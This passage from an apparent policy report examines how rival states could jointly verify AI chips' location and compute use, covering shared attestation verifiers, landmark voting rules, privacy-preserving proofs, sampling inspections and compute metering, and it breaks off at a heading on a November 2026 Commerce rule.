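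So a state can check the evidence without Nvidia's server, but it still relies on Nvidia's certificates and manifests. Using a second company's verifier may not remove that reliance. For example, Intel's service gives a combined verdict on an Intel processor and the Nvidia GPUs attached to it (Intel, 2026). It checks the processor itself but normally forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's NRAS. It can use a local verifier instead, but that verifier also gets its manifests and certificate status from Nvidia.

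### What a rival receives

The sample verdict that Intel published lists each GPU's model, driver version and VBIOS version. It also shows that secure boot is on and debugging is off, and marks a long series of checks "true". It does not include the chip's signed report or the measurements that NRAS compared. China could confirm that the American servers had issued such a verdict, but it could not repeat the comparison.

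Birkholz and colleagues point out that a relying party needs to trust only the verifier, instead of every company that makes or endorses a device. This is convenient for a bank with computers from ten manufacturers, but a rival state would receive one American signature in place of all the evidence.

The route the evidence takes also matters. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the *passport model*, the device sends its evidence to a verifier and shows the result to relying parties. In the *background-check model*, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier. China would be better off with the background-check model, because it could keep the evidence and choose the verifier.

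NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS says that the service runs in a protected environment that can attest to the software it runs. This could help China establish which code produced a verdict, but China would then have to trust the maker of the server's processor, probably another American company.

### How a single verifier can fail

The most damaging error would be a false clearance. If Nvidia signed firmware that under-reports a chip's work, as in the earlier example, it could also sign a new manifest to match. NRAS would find that the chip's measurements matched the manifest and pass the chip. If Nvidia had reused an old version number, the verdict would look the same as last month's, but a Chinese verifier that had kept last month's manifest would find that the measurements no longer matched it.

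Chips can fail attestation even when nobody has cheated. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists errors that occur when the service has no manifest for a chip's driver or VBIOS version. If Nvidia revokes the certificate behind a manifest, the owner has to switch to another version, according to the guide for Nvidia's Python tools. Thousands of compliant owners' chips could fail on the same day. A rival might suspect cheating if it saw only the failures and not the evidence showing which step went wrong.

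A national server could also withhold results. The United States might send China 990 passes from a data centre with 1,000 chips and withhold the ten failures. China would notice the gap only if it knew how many chips to expect. The server could include in every result a running number and a fingerprint of the previous result, so that China could detect an omission. Sending the evidence directly to both governments would be simpler.

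If NRAS goes down, Intel's service issues no combined verdict, and the random number may expire before the check can finish. Intel also warns that NRAS is not guaranteed to be available for requests without a service key from Nvidia. A rival that relied on NRAS could lose much of its ability to verify if a technical fault occurred or Nvidia cancelled its key.

The host state can cause a similar silence by blocking traffic between a landmark and the chips. Blocking can hide a chip's removal, though it cannot make a distant chip reply quickly. The silence is weak evidence, because company firewalls typically block outside pings, according to the unsigned outline on location checks. A second server abroad would not help, since the host could block that too. An agreement therefore needs a rule for silence. If a site misses every check for seven days, for example, inspectors could have the right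 to bring a landmark to the building within the next two days. The outline says that most network-flooding attacks last only hours, so a week would leave time to repair honest faults.

### Two verifiers, one set of evidence

The simplest alternative is for each state to run its own verifier on the same signed evidence. Each would want to choose the random number included in that evidence, to rule out a replayed answer. They could contribute one number each and have the chip sign a hash of the two combined, which will be new if either number is new.

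Birkholz and colleagues describe another method, in which a distributor regularly sends out a fresh identifier that several verifiers accept. Rivals would have to agree on the distributor, so combining two numbers looks easier.

If the two parties' verdicts differed, experts could go through the verification steps to find the cause, such as an outdated manifest or a stricter rule. Nvidia's software already lets a relying party add its own rules. Neither side could plausibly accuse the other of inventing the evidence unless somebody had copied the device key.

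Separate verifiers work well for checking a chip's identity and firmware, but they cannot settle disputes about its distance. Distance is estimated from how long the chip's reply took, and the chip's signature doesn't cover that time.

### Why a state can trust its own landmark

Suppose China runs a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur and challenges a chip in Johor. China picks the random number, knows where the server is and times the reply with its own clock. By the distance formula given earlier, a valid reply after 5 milliseconds means that whatever holds the device key is within 750 km of the server.

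If ten American landmarks report that the chip is in Texas, China can ignore them, because no false report can make a signal travel faster than light. If a landmark in Texas really did receive an equally quick reply at the same moment, somebody must have copied the key.

This works only while China controls the landmark. Malaysia, or anyone else with access to the building, might tamper with the clock or move the server, so the landmark needs physical protection. States can also test one another's landmarks. *VerLoc* (2021) describes a method for networks with no central authority, in which computers announce their positions, time their connections with one another and broadcast the results. A landmark that had moved far from its declared position would eventually produce timings inconsistent with that position.

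A slow reply still leaves the question open, and a state may have no landmark nearby. It then has to consider measurements from other parties.

### How many landmarks a vote needs

Suppose each landmark reports whether a chip is inside the permitted area. All the honest landmarks agree, and up to f landmarks lie. If all n landmarks report, the honest ones are sure of a majority only if:

n − f > f

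The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 2f + 1. One liar therefore requires three landmarks, and two liars require five.

Missing reports change the result. Take five landmarks, two of them dishonest. If the host state blocks two of the three honest ones, only three reports arrive, and the liars win by two to one. If up to m honest reports may go missing, a majority of the remaining reports is safe only with at least:

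n = 2f + m + 1

| Dishonest landmarks | Needed if every landmark reports | Needed if the same number of honest reports may go missing | Closest vote in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 to 2 |

A safer rule is to require f + 1 matching reports, however many arrive. With five landmarks, two of them liars, a verdict would need three matching reports. The liars could not supply three, so blocking honest landmarks could prevent a verdict but not produce a false one. Extra landmarks would make such deadlocks less likely.

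The formula is based on the number of dishonest landmarks, but one operator can corrupt all the landmarks it runs at once. If the United States and China each run two landmarks and a neutral body runs the fifth, the vote can withstand dishonesty by either state alone, but not by one state and the neutral body together. IAPS notes that cloud providers or large telecommunications companies usually own landmark servers. Thirty servers rented from one cloud company should probably count as one voter.

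Congestion can also make honest landmarks disagree, so real measurements are less clear-cut than yes-or-no votes. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a system that combines distance estimates from many servers, withstood up to 2% dishonest landmarks, or nine in a network of 450, while misclassifying 12% of the machines that lied about their location. A simple majority formula doesn't apply to this system because its landmarks are in different places and jointly estimate a position. Negotiators should treat 2f + 1 as a minimum and test the actual network.

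### A joint verdict

A joint body could collect the evidence, run the verifier and publish one result. States without their own experts could use that result, and the major powers would have only one result to dispute. Birkholz and colleagues observe that results can follow a common format even when the evidence differs from maker to maker. The body could therefore report on Nvidia and Huawei chips in the same format without showing either government the other's device data.

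Work on common formats has started, though only for American equipment. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a common format for Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is a draft that was due to expire on 22 November 2026.

States still could not check a joint body's verdicts unless they also received the evidence. The body's members would have to agree on its software, staff and building. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but they were referring to facilities for re-running AI work. A server that checks signatures would be far simpler to inspect.

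Separate verifiers and landmarks seem better for the United States and China, which can both afford them. The joint body could then serve smaller states and hear disputes, with the original evidence available to both sides.

### The price of sharing the work

| Arrangement | Servers | Delay | Likely disputes | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national verifier | One service | Shortest | Whether to believe the verdict | The rival sees only results |
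| A verifier for each state | Two services with their own manifests | Little more | Which manifest or rule applies | Both states see the full evidence |
| Landmarks run by several parties | Three to seven per area, under the voting rule | Seconds per chip | Blocked traffic and conflicting timings | Operators learn network addresses and reply times |
| Joint body | One shared service | Possibly days for a contested result | Appointments, votes and budgets | The body sees the evidence; states see results |

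The 40 landmarks discussed earlier were estimated to cost $900,000 in total over three years. If each served a separate area, having three landmarks in every area would cost $2.7 million over the same period, and having seven would cost $6.3 million, about the price of 210 H100s. Protecting landmarks on foreign soil would add to these costs.

The checks would take only about 2.2 seconds in total if seven landmarks, one after another, each repeated a 16-millisecond exchange 20 times. Data exposure is a more serious problem. The evidence identifies individual chips and their firmware, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can target a device more effectively if they know it runs weak firmware.

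### Four provisions for the first rule

Nvidia's tools already go some way towards letting several parties check the same evidence.

| Provision | What Nvidia's tools already offer | What a mandate could add |
|---|---|---|
| A published evidence format | A public format for stored Hopper and Blackwell evidence, in NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Source* | The same duty for every maker, and a format for landmark timings |
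| A configurable verifier address | Settings for the addresses of the verifier, manifest and status services | The same settings in Fleet Intelligence and any location tool |
| Several challengers | Evidence collection with any random number that the owner enters | A duty to answer every approved challenger, with a limit that stops anyone flooding the chips |
| Evidence that others can check later | A way to save evidence and verify it from a file | A duty to keep the manifests, certificate status and timings with it |

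Most of this is software on servers and host computers, so Commerce could include it in the final rule due in 2027. Including it would not commit Washington to sharing anything with Beijing, and any sharing would need separate legal permission. But if the rule leaves it out, the original verifier could be the only party able to use the evidence from the first years.

Some of the certificates needed to check stored evidence can expire before inspectors examine it. In Intel's sample, the chip's own certificate lasts until the year 9999, but the certificates behind the two manifests expire in October and December 2027. Inspectors checking the evidence in 2032 would have to apply the rules in force on the day the operator collected it. They would need the old manifests and a signed record of which certificates were valid that day.

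Parties checking the same evidence would also need to know the date of the original check. The random number shows only that the chip signed after somebody chose the number. If the operator publishes a fingerprint of the file on the day of the check, the parties can also tell that the evidence existed by then. Birkholz and colleagues advise deciding very early in the design how to prove that evidence is fresh, because the choice affects how many messages each check requires and whether different parties' systems can work together.

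## What attestation reveals about a chip's owner

A chip's owner has reason to care what its attestation evidence reveals once several parties can keep that evidence and recheck it years later. A single attestation reveals fairly little, but a year of monitoring data could show where and when a company trains its models. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects both attestations and monitoring data.

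### What leaves the data centre

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in an attestation result, and NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the monitoring agent sends.

| Information | Attestation result | Monitoring data |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The GPU's model and unique identifier | Serial numbers and identifiers for the GPU, server, disks and network cards |
| Software | Driver and firmware versions, and whether the measurements match the approved ones | The same versions, plus the operating system |
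| Configuration | Secure boot and debug settings; optionally, the GPU's links to switch chips | Processor type, memory and storage |
| Use | Nothing | How busy the GPU is, with what kind of arithmetic, and its traffic with other GPUs |
| Power | Nothing | Current draw, total energy and temperature |
| Location | Nothing | Public and private network addresses |

The signed evidence behind an attestation result also contains the firmware measurements. NVIDIA says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which would exclude a customer's prompts and model weights.

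By default, the agent sends monitoring data every minute, an inventory every hour and an attestation every 24 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. NVIDIA's *Settings* gives a default retention period of 365 days. At one reading a minute, that comes to 525,600 readings of each quantity per chip.

The service also stores a location for each machine. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia estimates location from reply delays, about as accurately as locating a machine by its internet address. Customers used to assign machines to compute zones by hand. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* show that the agent now does this automatically, but the notes don't explain how it determines the zone. They also show that a later version extended monitoring to the older A100, which Nvidia's launch description had left out.

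### What a year of records would show

If China obtained a year of these records from an American cloud company, it could count the serial numbers to learn the size of the fleet, and sort them by network address and compute zone to identify the sites. If machines stopped reporting from Ohio and the same serial numbers appeared in Texas a week later, China would know that the company had moved them.

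An analyst could also see when a large training run began, how many chips it used and when it ended. Thousands of chips work on one job in such a run, so their tensor cores (circuits for the matrix arithmetic in AI) and the links between them become busy together, often for weeks. Nvidia records integer tensor activity separately and describes it as important for analysing inference (running a finished model). A shift towards integer activity might therefore suggest that the company had finished training and begun serving users.

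Military use would be harder to recognise. Double-precision arithmetic matters more for physics simulations than for most AI, so months of it at a government laboratory might suggest weapons research. If a contractor's chips became busy before every naval exercise, that might suggest military work. Analysts would misread some of these clues, particularly where many customers share the same machines, but intelligence services are used to working with weaker evidence.

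The service also checks each machine against Nvidia's database of known security flaws, so the records would show an attacker which machines to try first.

An owner can turn much of this off. Nvidia's example settings leave out the component that collects detailed profiling data. It is unclear whether the foreign cloud providers that must now use the service will have the same choice.

### Why full telemetry would be hard to share

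A customer in Malaysia might accept minute-by-minute monitoring to get the best chips. Mutual verification would require the United States to give China the same data about chips in the United States, perhaps including those in U.S. weapons laboratories. Washington would almost certainly refuse, and China would be no more willing to share such data with the United States.

Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever collects it. They would limit verification to large-scale projects. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that extensive transparency could worsen the race between rivals by speeding up the transfer of technology between them.

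Collecting the data under a first mandate would also make later talks harder. If Washington began collecting usage data from Gulf data centres in 2028, a Gulf state invited to join an agreement in 2032 would know that Washington already had four years of its companies' schedules. Washington could promise to delete them, but nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy.

A location check needs none of this data. Fleet Intelligence has separate settings for attestation, inventory and metrics, so a mandate could require the attestation without the metrics.

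### Answering yes or no

The simplest way to protect the owner's privacy is for the verifier to answer an agreed question without revealing the data behind the answer. The verifier checks the chip's evidence as usual, then signs a result containing only the random number from the challenge and either "true" or "false".

Nvidia's format comes close to this. It puts the overall verdict in one signed token and the details of each device in others, so an owner could share only the verdict. The overall token also contains a fingerprint of the details, which would let the owner show later which details the verdict was based on.

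The verifier still sees everything, unless a guarantee processor beside the chip produces the answer instead.

Answers that each reveal little can also reveal a lot together. If China could repeatedly ask whether an American fleet exceeded a number of its choosing, it could halve the range of possible sizes each time and find the exact size of a fleet of up to 100,000 chips in 17 questions. An agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance.

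### Signing as a member of a group

An ordinary attestation identifies the chip because its certificate covers only that chip's key. A *group signature* shows that a member of a group signed, but not which one.

1. An issuer, such as the chipmaker, checks the chip by ordinary attestation.
2. The chip creates a new secret, and the issuer gives it a membership credential for that secret without seeing the secret.
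3. When a landmark sends a random number, the chip signs it and attaches a proof that it has a valid credential.
4. The landmark checks the reply with a public key that is the same for the whole group.

In some versions, a group manager can identify the signer. Rival states would want a version without that power, or would give the power to a quorum.

The standard for trusted platform modules, the security chips in many PCs, has included anonymous attestation since the early 2000s. Intel used a related scheme for the protected mode of its processors before moving its server customers to ordinary certificates. Nvidia's list of attestation fields includes a unique identifier but no anonymous alternative. A firmware update could probably add one if the chip has enough protected memory for a second secret.

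Even with a group signature, a reply reveals its source network address to the landmark, and an unusual firmware version might narrow the group to a handful of machines. A relay at the edge of the data centre could hide individual addresses but would add a small delay. Chips could also prove that their firmware is on the approved list without revealing the version, although this would take more firmware work.

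### Sealing an inventory

A *cryptographic commitment* fixes information without revealing it. The method described earlier for a secret detection threshold also works for a list of chips.

1. The state writes an entry for each chip, with its public key and site.
2. It fingerprints each entry together with its own random number, combines the fingerprints as in a public update log, and gives the final one to its rival.
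3. The rival later picks an entry by its number.
4. The state reveals the entry, its random number and the other fingerprints needed to recompute the final one.

The rival learns about one chip and knows that the state wrote its entry before hearing which chip was chosen. States could do this today with ordinary software, and the chip needs only a device key from the factory.

Nvidia's *Reports* describes a less private option, an inventory file that the company signs so that third parties can check that nobody has altered it. The signature covers the whole file, so the owner cannot show one row and hide the others. Nvidia could offer a sealed version by signing the final fingerprint instead. Either signature would show where the list came from, but not whether its entries were true.

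### Proving a fact about the list

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state could use one to prove that its sealed inventory lists no more than 20,000 chips at any site.

1. Both sides write the statement as a set of arithmetic conditions on the entries.
2. The state's computer tests the conditions on the real entries and produces a proof, which is a relatively small file.
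3. The rival's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint of the sealed inventory. The chance of a false statement passing is negligible.

Ordinary servers should be able to produce proofs about a list of this size without any change to the AI chips. Proofs about AI calculations are much harder. IFP notes that blockchain applications have driven progress in these methods but involve vastly less data than AI calculations. It therefore recommends special hardware, and thinks a three-year programme costing about $30 million could develop the design far enough for industry to take over.

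| Method | Readiness on present AI chips | What the chip needs from the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no result | In use | Device key and root of trust |
| Group signature | Proven in PCs, but absent from Nvidia's published format | Protected memory for a second secret |
| Sealed inventory | Ready | Device key |
| Proof about an inventory | Feasible with some software development | Device key |
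| Proof about an AI calculation | Too expensive | A trustworthy way to record the calculation |

### When one chip answers for several

Suppose a data centre declares 1,000 chips but has secretly moved 300 of them elsewhere. Inspectors send 1,000 challenges and receive 1,000 valid group signatures, because 300 of the remaining chips have each answered twice. Inspectors can't count the chips this way unless they can tell when two replies come from the same chip.

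A pseudonym that lasts for one inspection period solves this problem. The chip computes it as follows:

P = bˣ mod p

Here x is the chip's secret, b is a number derived from the name of the period, and p is a large prime number that everyone uses. "Mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 23, two chips would have these pseudonyms:

| | First quarter, b = 5 | Second quarter, b = 7 |
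|---|---|---|
| Chip A, x = 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Chip B, x = 9 | 11 | 15 |

Chip A produces 8 throughout the first quarter, so if it replied twice, inspectors would see 8 both times and count one chip. In the second quarter it produces 4. With realistically large numbers, nobody without the secret could tell that the two values came from the same chip. The chip also has to prove that x is the secret in its membership credential, or it could invent a new secret for each reply. Anonymous attestation in trusted platform modules already offers pseudonyms of this kind.

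For the count to be reliable, the issuer must give each chip only one credential. All sites must use the same period name and inspectors must compare their lists, or a state could truck chips from one site to another and have them counted twice. Nobody may reuse a period name, because the old pseudonyms would then reappear. The owner's computer can enforce this last rule by refusing to pass on an old name.

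Inspectors who count chips by serial number can get the count wrong even when nobody cheats. Nvidia's release notes list a bug, since fixed, that made its Fleet Intelligence software report duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. An inspector relying on those numbers would have counted too few chips.

Even with pseudonyms, a server with 300 stolen secrets can pass for 300 chips, so inspectors still have to look at some of the hardware.

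### Checking 300 chips out of 100,000

A state gives its rival a sealed inventory of 100,000 chips, and 1% of them, or 1,000, are not where the inventory places them. The rival picks 300 entries at random and inspects those chips in person. The formula used earlier for altered chips gives the chance of finding at least one that is out of place:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

| Share of chips out of place | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
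|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 26% |

A sample of 300 would work almost equally well for a million chips, because the result depends on the share out of place and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. It depends much more on these assumptions:

- The state seals the inventory before the rival chooses, and the choice is random.
- The state cannot return a missing chip before the inspector arrives. Two days' notice might be enough for a truck.
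- Inspectors recognise every chip that is out of place. If they miss one in five, the chance falls from 95% to 91%.
- Every entry refers to a different chip. A state could list 500 chips twice and hide another 500, and the total would still match its purchase records. The chance of drawing both entries for any of the duplicated chips is under 0.5%. A pseudonym count would expose the trick by finding only 99,500 chips.
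- Undeclared chips never enter the sample. If the state has another 20,000 chips in a building it left off the inventory, inspectors will not find them even by checking all 100,000 entries.

A misplaced chip could result from a recording error rather than cheating by the state. If a warehouse misrecorded 1% of its chips, a sample of 300 would contain about three errors, so the agreement would need to set a tolerable error rate.

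Each inspection opens only 0.3% of the sealed inventory, but it reveals sites much faster than it reveals individual chips. A site with a tenth of the fleet is almost certain to appear in the first sample, and a site with only 300 chips has a 59% chance of appearing. States should therefore expect to declare their sites and use the sealed inventory to protect details about each site's contents.

### Privacy in the first rule or later

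Protecting privacy from the start matters partly because it helps maintain trust. A mandate that collected usage data would give Chinese officials a stronger complaint than they had in the H20 dispute, and it might drive away more foreign customers. Some data-protection laws also treat network addresses as personal data when someone can link them to an individual, so collecting fewer addresses lowers the risk that another country will block the data transfer.

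Chipmakers can reply that anonymous signatures would add complicated code to the firmware that guards the device key. A mistake in that code could expose the key, which would compromise both the location check and the owner's privacy. Chipmakers can also argue that Commerce will probably have only a year to write its rule.

Investigators have an even stronger objection to anonymous replies. If a chip licensed for Malaysia replies from Shenzhen, they can use its identifier to trace the sale, the distributor and the distributor's other purchases. With a group signature, they would learn only that some genuine chip was in Shenzhen. Anonymous replies would therefore be a mistake in a first export mandate.

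These objections do not justify collecting full telemetry. Usage data might help detect illegal remote access, but Commerce could demand it from suspected companies instead of collecting it from everyone. The final rule due in 2027 could require reporting of a chip's identity, firmware state and location, and leave usage data with the owner. Nvidia's agent already has an offline mode that writes its readings to local files, which an owner could keep in case a later agreement requires a record of total usage.

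Commerce should also set a longer retention period for records of who owned each chip than for minute-by-minute usage records. A longer ownership history is more useful to an agreement, whereas accumulated usage records mostly become a larger target for spies. Chipmakers could reserve protected memory for a second secret in their next design, so that they could add anonymous replies through a firmware update if an agreement called for them.

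## From locating chips to accounting for compute

A limit on AI training would cap the amount of calculation, which inspectors cannot determine from a chip's identity or location. *Compute accounting* means measuring how much calculation a set of chips performed, over what period and for what kind of work. It depends on inventories and location checks, because inspectors have to know which chips to measure.

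### The most that 10,000 chips could have done

Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips in one data centre, and location checks place them there for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the most the chips could have done is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Chips rarely reach this ceiling, because they spend part of the time idle or waiting for data. Their *utilisation* is the share of possible operations they perform. At 40% utilisation, the total would be about 3.1 × 10²⁵.

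Location and inventory data support only the ceiling, and its usefulness depends on the limit in the agreement. The EU AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari notes. The ceiling cannot show that these chips stayed below that figure, because they would pass it within the 90 days at 13% utilisation. But they would need 116 days at full speed to reach 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in an American executive order that the government revoked in January 2025. If the agreement used that limit, the ceiling alone would show that the chips stayed below it for the 90 days.

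An agreement could therefore excuse small sites from further measurement if they could not pool their work. For example, 300 of these chips running at full speed for a year could not reach 10²⁵ operations. Negotiators would also have to specify the number format, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The ceiling covers only known chips, so another 5,000 in an undeclared building would raise the true maximum by half.

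### How much the chips worked

To measure how much compute was used, rather than only the maximum possible, inspectors need a counter in each chip. Ansari, citing the research organisation RAND, reports that H100s already contain counters for operations, instructions, memory use, power and traffic with other chips.

1. On the first day, the verifier sends each chip a random number. The chip signs it together with the counter's current reading.
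2. The verifier repeats this on day 90.
3. It subtracts the first reading from the second and adds up the differences. At 40% utilisation, each chip's count would have risen by about 3.1 × 10²¹.

The verifier's own clock times both readings, and the owner reveals one total per chip instead of a minute-by-minute record.

A dishonest owner could defeat today's counters. Ansari considers them the weakest of three approaches to metering, because they are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. An owner who could reset a counter halfway through the period would halve the reported work. A counter attached to one arithmetic circuit would also miss work moved to another circuit.

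Even a counter that no one has tampered with can give a misleading total if it is too small. A 64-bit counter that recorded every operation would return to zero after about five hours at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Counting in millions of operations would extend this to more than 500 years, but designers have to choose that unit before they make the chip.

Electricity use offers an independent check on the counters. By the rough equivalence given earlier, 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, or 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day. If the counters showed almost no work while the building drew nearly full power, the owner would need to explain the discrepancy. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way.

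Petrie's small licence-checking blocks, mentioned earlier, would also track use. Each holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would leave enough room for defences against physical attack. For rival states, an allowance that somebody has to renew raises the same problem as an operating licence. A counter that only records work avoids this problem.

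### Which chips worked together

A total of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations could have gone into one large model or ten smaller ones. To tell the difference, inspectors need to know which chips exchanged data over the fast links between them.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypting those links to verify a cluster's size. Before two chips communicated, each would prove its identity with its device key. The chips would then agree on a temporary key for the link, and each would log its partner's identity and the volume of traffic. Inspectors could combine the logs to map the cluster, and hiding a link from them would require false logs at both ends. If they found two groups of 5,000 chips with no traffic between them, they could tentatively attribute half the ceiling to each group.

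The simplest way to deceive inspectors would be to send the data by a route the chips do not log, such as the host computers' ordinary network. Training methods that need little communication make this easier. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, which was trained on scattered machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, the machines would make about 3,400 exchanges over 90 days, which an owner might pass off as routine file transfers. Ansari also cites research that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training by a factor of 100, though it was still unclear how far such methods could keep up with frontier training.

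Link logs are therefore good evidence that chips worked together but weak evidence that they did not. Inspectors would also want records from network cards and switches, and an agreement might have to treat all of a company's chips as one cluster unless the company could show otherwise.

### Training or inference

If an agreement restricts training but lets companies run finished models freely, inspectors have to distinguish training from running models, which is called inference. The two make different demands on a chip's arithmetic circuits, memory and links, and software can learn to recognize the patterns. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data such as records from an MIT supercomputer identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

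That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag 19 training jobs and wrongly flag 49 others, so 28% of its alarms would be right. That rate is acceptable if an alarm leads to a question, but not if it leads to an accusation of breaking a treaty.

The 95% figure also comes from settings where nobody was trying to fool the classifier. An owner could add pointless calculations, slow the training down or mix it with other jobs, and Ansari found no systematic test against such tricks. Training and inference are also becoming less distinct. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large numbers of answers and then learns from the best ones, so much of training looks like inference.

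Checking whether a model's weights change would give stronger evidence, because training changes them and inference does not. A chip could periodically sign a fingerprint of the memory that holds the weights. If the fingerprint stayed the same for a week, the chip was probably serving a finished model. But an owner could point the check at an unused copy while training another model elsewhere in memory, so inspectors would also need to know which program was running. Protected hardware can attest to that in principle, but Ansari says governments can't rely on this for AI chips without more research.

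### When several runs produce one model

A developer can also divide training into parts that each look harmless. Ansari cites a RAND calculation about BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, its developers could have hidden that training as 58 runs of 10²² each.

To connect such runs, inspectors can use the saved states that developers already keep in case a machine fails. Each contains the weights at one moment in training. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this, building on an earlier method called *proof of learning*.

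1. Firmware on the chip occasionally takes a fingerprint of the weights and stores it or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
3. The developer produces a training record, with data, settings and saved states that match the fingerprints.
4. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that each leads from one saved state to the next.

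Shavit judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for this and suggested repeating the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted. The cluster could be fairly small. The run in the example took 900,000 chip-days, so repeating 0.1% of it would take 100 similar chips nine days.

Inspectors could detect that a training run had been divided into parts by checking where each part started. A legitimate run begins either with random weights, which inspectors can recreate from the developer's starting number, or with the saved state of an earlier run. If the developer had to declare the starting point of each run, and inspectors repeated the first stretch to check it, they could trace the 58 pieces back to one model and add up the operations. Comparing fingerprints of the weights would not be enough, because the developer could change a single weight between runs to produce a new fingerprint.

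Repeating the same training on different machines gives slightly different results, so a checker has to tolerate small mismatches. Researchers had shown that a cheat could use this tolerance to forge a proof of learning. Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested new checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The checks required developers to commit to the random starting number in advance, and relied on models' tendency to remember recent training data especially well. They caught every attack on proof of learning known at the time, but were tested on models far smaller than frontier models. In April 2026, Ansari still classed proof of training as a research problem.

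Even a perfect record would leave some loopholes. Ansari describes *distillation*, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller one. The smaller model starts from random weights, and an accurate record of its training can fall below the limit. Inspectors would have to ask where its training data came from, and an agreement would have to specify whether the teacher's operations count toward the limit.

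### How ready the methods are

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates their readiness on four levels, from currently deployable to speculative, and uses the more cautious rating where sources disagree. The ratings below are the most relevant to compute accounting.

| Mechanism | What it can establish | Ansari's rating |
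|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which equipment is on site | Currently deployable |
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours that each customer bought | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how active a site is | Currently deployable; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Workload classification | The likely kind of work | Currently deployable with co-operative owners; near-term against cheats |
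| Chip registry | How many chips should exist | Near-term |
| Location check by software | Where known chips are | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | How much each chip calculated | Requires research and development |
| Attestation of a workload | Which program ran | Requires research and development |
| Proof of training | How a developer produced a model | Requires research and development |
| Chip-level networking limits | The largest possible cluster | Speculative |

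A government can therefore measure compute use fairly well when the owner co-operates. Rival states need methods that work without the owner's co-operation, and those are the least developed. Physical inspection is the main exception, though inspectors cannot watch a data centre continuously at reasonable cost.

The "near-term" rating for classification that can withstand cheating may be too generous, given the lack of tests. A protected counter might be easier to build than its rating suggests, because the taxonomy's "on-chip metering" category also covers far more ambitious designs, such as Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees. Ansari recommends adapting existing counters for domestic rules and using enclosed processors for international ones. A counter that firmware cannot reset, combined with inspections, would be a reasonable middle course for the first mutual checks.

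### What software can add later

Each feature needed for compute accounting has a part that can wait for an update and a part that cannot.

| Feature | Software can add later | Has to be in the silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant counter | Signed readings of an existing counter | A counter that covers all the arithmetic circuits and that nobody can turn back |
| Trusted clock | Times supplied by a verifier that contacts the chip regularly | A clock the owner cannot stop or reset, for sites without a connection |
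| Protected log | A log on ordinary disks, with each entry tied to the one before | A little permanent memory for the latest entry's fingerprint and number |
| Signed link identities | The exchange of identities and the record of traffic | Encryption circuits fast enough for the links |
| Spare capacity in the root of trust | New measuring and signing code | Unused memory, processing time and fuses |

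Each chip needs only about 40 bytes of protected memory, to store the number and fingerprint of its latest log entry. The owner can store the logs themselves, because any change to an old entry would break the chain of fingerprints. If the owner deleted the last week and presented the shorter log as complete, the chip's record of the latest entry would expose the deletion. If each chip wrote a 200-byte entry every hour, 90 days of logs would take up 432 kilobytes per chip and about 4.3 gigabytes for all 10,000 chips, which fits on a memory stick.

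If chipmakers could include only one of these features, the counter would be the best choice, since firmware cannot reconstruct a count of work that the hardware never recorded. The clock matters least, because verifiers can use their own clocks wherever they can reach the chips. Fast encryption on the links would probably take the most design effort and reduce performance the most. The basic features suggested earlier, such as a protected key and spare fuses, would let a chip sign its measurements but would not take the measurements.

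New silicon takes about three years to reach the market, which is a reason to reserve these features now. The objection is that operation counts may become a poor measure of danger. Ansari notes that developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, and that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. A meter ordered in 2027 could arrive after the threshold it was meant to check had become obsolete. This is a good reason to keep thresholds out of the silicon. A meter records the same data whatever the threshold is, so negotiators can lower the threshold without changing the chip.

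### The Commerce rule of November 2026

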